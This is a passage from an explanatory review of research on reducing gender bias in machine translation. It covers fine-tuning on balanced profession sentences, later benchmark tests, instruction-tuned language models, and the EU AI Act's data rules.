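Tomalin and colleagues reject one rival method with the help of Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*. The method concerns word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias as

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

where each word stands for its list of numbers. The result is high for words that resemble "he" more than "she". The researchers then altered words such as "nurse" to make their score zero.

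Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words by the original scores, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program sorted them into two groups by similarity alone. Even after the correction, the groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time. The correction had mostly hidden the bias. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to feminine words such as "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher".

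The same could be true of a fine-tuned translation system. Elastic Weight Consolidation keeps the important parameters near their old values, so many of the old associations probably survive. The system that Tomalin and colleagues recommend still did 8.4 points better on sentences that fit the stereotype, and they didn't examine what remained inside it. Gonen and Goldberg thought that removing bias during training was the right approach, the opposite of the Cambridge conclusion, but the training method they tested left plenty of bias too, with a match of 85.6%.

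Hidden bias is less worrying in a translation system than in word embeddings. A developer might build embeddings into a program that sorts job applications, where the hidden associations could affect who gets an interview. People mostly use only the translations from a translation system, so an association that never affects those does little harm. It would matter if it brought the old bias back in sentences unlike WinoMT's, and the 2021 experiments can't show whether it does.

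### Two genders

Tomalin and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with equal numbers of men and women is balanced only for those two genders. They note that English speakers increasingly use "they" for non-binary people. Languages such as German lack a widely accepted equivalent, which is a reasonable excuse for limiting the experiments to two genders. But this limit still leaves a gap in the ethical argument that language technology should not marginalise people because of their gender.

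Most of the field shares the limitation. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues found that 105 of 133 papers treated gender as binary. Translation services that offer alternatives for ambiguous sentences also give only a masculine and a feminine version.

Fine-tuning may have an advantage that the 2021 paper mentions only in passing. A person who writes new sentences can include gender-neutral forms that the original corpus lacks, whereas downsampling and upsampling change only how often existing forms occur, and the swapping scheme exchanges masculine words for feminine ones. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne had already extended fine-tuning to neutral forms in 2020.

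## Later tests and reception, late 2020 to 2026

WinoMT scores only one of the two people in each sentence, so a system can do well by giving both people the pronoun's gender. In late 2020, a few months before the paper with Tomalin appeared, Saunders and colleagues extended the test to check the other person too, and found that their own method had this fault.

### When everyone takes the pronoun's gender

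The researchers fine-tuned a model on the version of the profession set without WinoMT's professions, and used the model for lattice rescoring. Gender accuracy in German rose 22.2 points, from 60.1% to 82.3%. But the translations also gave the pronoun's gender to the other person in the sentence more often, by 27.4 points in German and 29.7 in Spanish. After fine-tuning, the pronoun's gender matched the wrong person more often than the right one. The researchers suggested that a model trained on sentences about one person may apply the gender to whoever comes first. In about two thirds of WinoMT's sentences, the pronoun refers to the person mentioned second.

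In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", nothing indicates the designer's gender, so translating the designer as a woman is not a mistake in itself, though it would be if an earlier sentence had introduced the designer as a man. The result also means that much of the gain on WinoMT may come from detecting "she" in the sentence, which is easier than working out whom it refers to. Tomalin and colleagues cite this study in 2021 but don't report the result. The check did not cover the system they recommended, which used Elastic Weight Consolidation instead of lattice rescoring.

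Saunders and colleagues reduced the problem with tags, extra symbols that mark which gender a particular word should have in the translation. In their most successful version, the training sentences had two people of different genders and no gendered pronoun. In "the trainer and the choreographer finished the work", for example, one tag marked the trainer as feminine and another marked the choreographer as masculine. When the test sentences were tagged too, the system gave the other person the pronoun's gender more often than before fine-tuning by only 1.1 points in German and 0.3 points in Spanish. Accuracy was 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish.

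The system depends on someone supplying the tags. Without them in the test sentences, German accuracy fell to 57.5%, below the original system's 60.1%. The researchers then used a separate language model, RoBERTa, to identify whom each pronoun referred to and add the tag. Its choices matched human judgement in 84% of sentences, and German accuracy reached 79.9%, with a rise of 3.7 points for the other person. So the method can work on ordinary text, but a separate program has to work out whom each pronoun refers to, because the system does not learn this from the profession set.

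They also tried gender-neutral forms, with an invented placeholder article and noun ending, and tested the system on WinoMT sentences rewritten with "they". The best Spanish version used the neutral form for the right person 56.5% of the time, up from 4.2% before fine-tuning. No German version did better than 27.3%. This was only a proof of concept, but it showed that a few hundred new sentences can teach a system forms that its original corpus lacks.

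### More natural sentences

WinoMT's sentences resemble those in the profession set, so WinoMT scores alone don't show how well the method works on other text. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested the method on SMaLL-100, a single system that translates between many languages. Fine-tuning on the 388 German sentence pairs raised WinoMT accuracy in German from 57.4% to 78.0%, much as it had at Cambridge, and hardly affected general translation quality.

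Lee and colleagues then used MT-GenEval, a set of more realistic sentences in which the person's gender is clear. Each sentence has a second version that differs only in gender, so a program can list the words that appear only in the feminine translation or only in the masculine one. They introduced a strict measure, explicit accuracy, which counts a translation as correct only if it contains words unique to the right gender and none unique to the wrong one. Fine-tuning on the profession set raised explicit accuracy from 54.7% to 58.7%, a gain of 4.0 points, compared with 20.6 on WinoMT.

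The two scales are not directly comparable, since a good translation can fail the strict measure by using different words from the reference. But this does not explain the whole difference, because Lee and colleagues' own method gained 13.0 points on the same sentences. It fine-tunes the system on ordinary sentences containing gendered words and trains it to represent sentences about women similarly to one another and differently from sentences about men. Correction after training can therefore achieve more on natural text than the profession set did. The profession set still narrowed the gap in explicit accuracy between men and women from 10.0 points to 4.0.

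### A simpler cure for forgetting

Naik and colleagues at Microsoft looked for an easier way to preserve general translation quality than Elastic Weight Consolidation or lattice rescoring. They mixed the profession set with a few hundred random sentence pairs from the original training corpus, so that the system kept training on ordinary translations alongside the new sentences.

They also generated a balanced dataset from the corpus itself. In early tests, they machine-translated gender-swapped English sentences, as the Cambridge researchers had done, but the results were poor, perhaps because the translation system was itself biased. They then changed the existing translations instead. A program found the noun for the profession and the other words that had to agree with it, and a dictionary supplied most of the new forms. For example, "Le soldat allemand est très content" became "La soldate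 allemande est très contente".

The table shows gender accuracy on WinoMT, with the average change in BLEU on news tests in brackets.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 55.8 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
| Profession set | 76.8 (−0.6) | 78.2 (−1.1) | 56.8 (−0.7) |
| Profession set and random sentences | 75.9 (−0.1) | 72.2 (−0.4) | 55.8 (+0.3) |
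| Automatically balanced sentences | 77.2 (−0.1) | 70.6 (−0.1) | 57.3 (−0.1) |

Random sentences prevented most of the forgetting. They lowered accuracy by about a point in Spanish and Italian, but by six points in French. Using them requires access to some of the original training data, as does Elastic Weight Consolidation.

The automatically generated sentences worked about as well as the handmade ones in Spanish and Italian, even though there were only 413 of them in Spanish. In French they were less accurate and introduced a new error. The program sometimes changed "he" to "she" in the English but left "il" in the French, so the system learned to translate "she" as "il".

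Naik and colleagues also found the fault that Saunders and colleagues had measured. Given "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", their fine-tuned French systems translated both people as women. This happened often in all three languages, with both the handmade sentences and the automatic ones.

### Balancing the data before training

These tests all concern corrections to a finished system. The claim by Tomalin and colleagues also depends on the failure of the alternative, which is to change the training data. Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), working with Amazon, succeeded with a version of that approach. In *GFST*, they added gender-balanced sentences to the corpus and trained new systems from scratch.

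The researchers started with ordinary English text that had no translations. A program picked out sentences that had pronouns of one gender and no words of the other, and an existing system translated them. A second program then analysed the grammar of each translation and threw away those of sentences about women that contained a masculine word, and those of sentences about men that contained a feminine one. This was wasteful, because nouns for things have a gender too. A correct German sentence about a woman's share of sorrows was lost because "Anteil" (share) is masculine. But very few wrong translations got through. They kept 428,000 feminine sentences for German, matched them with as many masculine ones, and added both to the original 5.2 million pairs.

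Average accuracy across five languages rose from 52.4% to 58.8%. In German it rose from 75.5% to 85.4%, while BLEU barely changed (41.7 to 41.8). Adding the same number of randomly chosen sentences raised the average only to 52.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from selecting sentences by gender. In a small human check, accuracy rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian, but did not improve in Russian. On natural speech from MuST-SHE, accuracy for feminine words rose from 32.5% to 41.9% in Italian and from 57.5% to 60.9% in French.

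This counts against any general claim that balancing data before training fails or harms quality. The Cambridge schemes had balanced the English side without controlling the German side, whereas Choubey and colleagues checked the translations. However, they kept all of the original biased corpus, so the enlarged corpus still contained more masculine sentences than feminine ones. They also needed a finished, biased system to produce the new translations. Their result therefore supports adding good data before training more than the Guidelines' requirement to correct the bias in any dataset first.

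An earlier version of the study, *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021), tests timing directly by comparing fine-tuning with retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the original systems on the same new sentences, mixed with ordinary sentences to prevent forgetting. Average accuracy was 55.9% with fine-tuning and 58.8% with retraining. Retraining did better in all five languages except French, though Italian accounted for most of the difference. Costa-jussà and de Jorge had found a small advantage for fine-tuning in 2020, so neither approach is consistently better. Choubey and colleagues suggest considering fine-tuning because it takes less computation.

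None of these studies compared retraining on the Amazon data with fine-tuning on the profession set in the same system. Lee and colleagues came closest, but they used both datasets only for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the profession set gave 78.0% on WinoMT, compared with 59.9% for the Amazon data. On the more natural sentences, the gap narrowed to 58.7% against 57.3%.

No method for reducing gender bias in machine translation has emerged as the best. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues found that 51 of 133 papers proposed a way to reduce it. Ten relied on special training and nine on fine-tuning with selected data. Others proposed rewriting finished translations or intervening during translation. Researchers generally tested each method on a benchmark suited to it, or in only a few languages, which makes the results hard to compare. Only 40 of the 133 papers used people to measure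 bias, and 118 dealt with isolated sentences, although a person's gender often becomes clear only from an earlier sentence. The reviewers concluded that no single technical fix is likely to solve the problem, because it has social causes and language and ideas of fairness keep changing.

### Large language models

By 2024, half of the new papers in the review dealt with large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models mostly on text in single languages. Early models were no less biased than dedicated translation systems. Lee and colleagues found that the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 54.3% on WinoMT across ten languages, while NLLB-200, a dedicated system, averaged 62.4%.

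Developers usually finish such a model with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. This corrects the model after its main training, though it rarely targets gender. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of instruction tuning on English-to-Italian translation by comparing three related models of the same size. Llama 2 is a general model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on a large amount of multilingual and translated text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks.

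The researchers added two measures besides the usual accuracy score. One is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model translates the profession correctly with both "he" and "she", which it can't do by following a stereotype. The other is how often the model chooses a masculine form when the sentence uses "they" and doesn't indicate the person's gender.

| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
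|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for men (%) | 80.8 | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Accuracy for women (%) | 23.3 | 22.6 | 52.0 |
| Right with both "he" and "she" (%) | 13.1 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| Masculine when gender is open (%) | 85.3 | 85.6 | 75.2 |

More translated text did not improve the results. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women, lowered it by 5.5 points for men, and nearly tripled the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right.

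Manna and colleagues also measured attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. In one part of the network, attention to the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before instruction tuning, but the translations improved only afterwards. They suggest that TowerBase had already learned to detect the pronoun, and that instruction tuning taught it to use that information. The evidence is correlational, and they say it is unclear which part of the tuning helped.

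This fits the Cambridge view that a later, much smaller stage of training can change how a system handles gender. It supports the profession set itself less strongly, because the tuning used many kinds of translation tasks and nobody designed it to balance men and women. The models were also old by 2026, and the best of the three still got the gender wrong for nearly half the women.

A model fine-tuned for a narrow task could still outperform a much larger one. In *Translate With Care* (2025), GPT-4 chose a gender-neutral pronoun in only 2.5% of the cases testing for bias. A fine-tuned version of mBART, an older, smaller translation model, did so in 93.4%. As with the profession set, the training examples resembled the test examples.

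Other corrections worked less well on sentences that leave gender open. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) gives an example with an ambiguous pronoun, in which the debiased Spanish, French and Russian systems still produced only masculine words for "mechanic". The Ukrainian system now included a feminine form.

### How others have used the two papers

Machine translation researchers have widely used the 2020 engineering paper. Naik and colleagues translated its profession set into French and Italian, Lee and colleagues used its method as a standard baseline, and Manna and colleagues list it among the main approaches to reducing bias.

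Choubey and colleagues cite the 2021 paper in one clause, as another example of training on gender-swapped sentences. Saunders (2021) cites it in her survey, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, for the practical point that removing bias from data before training may not be feasible. The review by Savoldi and colleagues cites both engineering papers from 2020 but not the 2021 paper. The omission means little, because the reviewers included only papers from a computational linguistics archive, and the 2021 paper appeared in an ethics journal.

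In the textbook chapter *Ethics and machine translation*, Moorkens (2022) discusses many of the same ethical issues, including the idea that technology is never neutral and can nudge its users. But he cites Tomalin and colleagues only for their method, fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset, in a list of ways to reduce bias. He gives more attention to the translators whose work companies reuse as training data, usually without further payment and often without giving them any control over it.

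These few works contain little discussion of the paper's ethical argument. None examines the comparison with behaviour-guiding technology or the claim that a corpus which reflects society is not biased. Philosophers or lawyers may have discussed the paper elsewhere.

### From guidelines to law

The Guidelines of 2019 were voluntary, but the European Union has since made some of their advice about data into law. Article 10 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Developers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

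This is narrower than the Guidelines' requirement about "any given data set". High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, mark exams or help to decide asylum claims. General translation is not listed as high-risk, and the Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can exempt a system from the high-risk category. Article 10 therefore probably doesn't apply to an ordinary translation service.

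The article also does not require developers to correct a bias before training begins. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's parameters, which would include the sentences used for fine-tuning. A developer could argue that a carefully balanced set of these sentences is an appropriate measure, but no court has settled the question.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A few days beforehand, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
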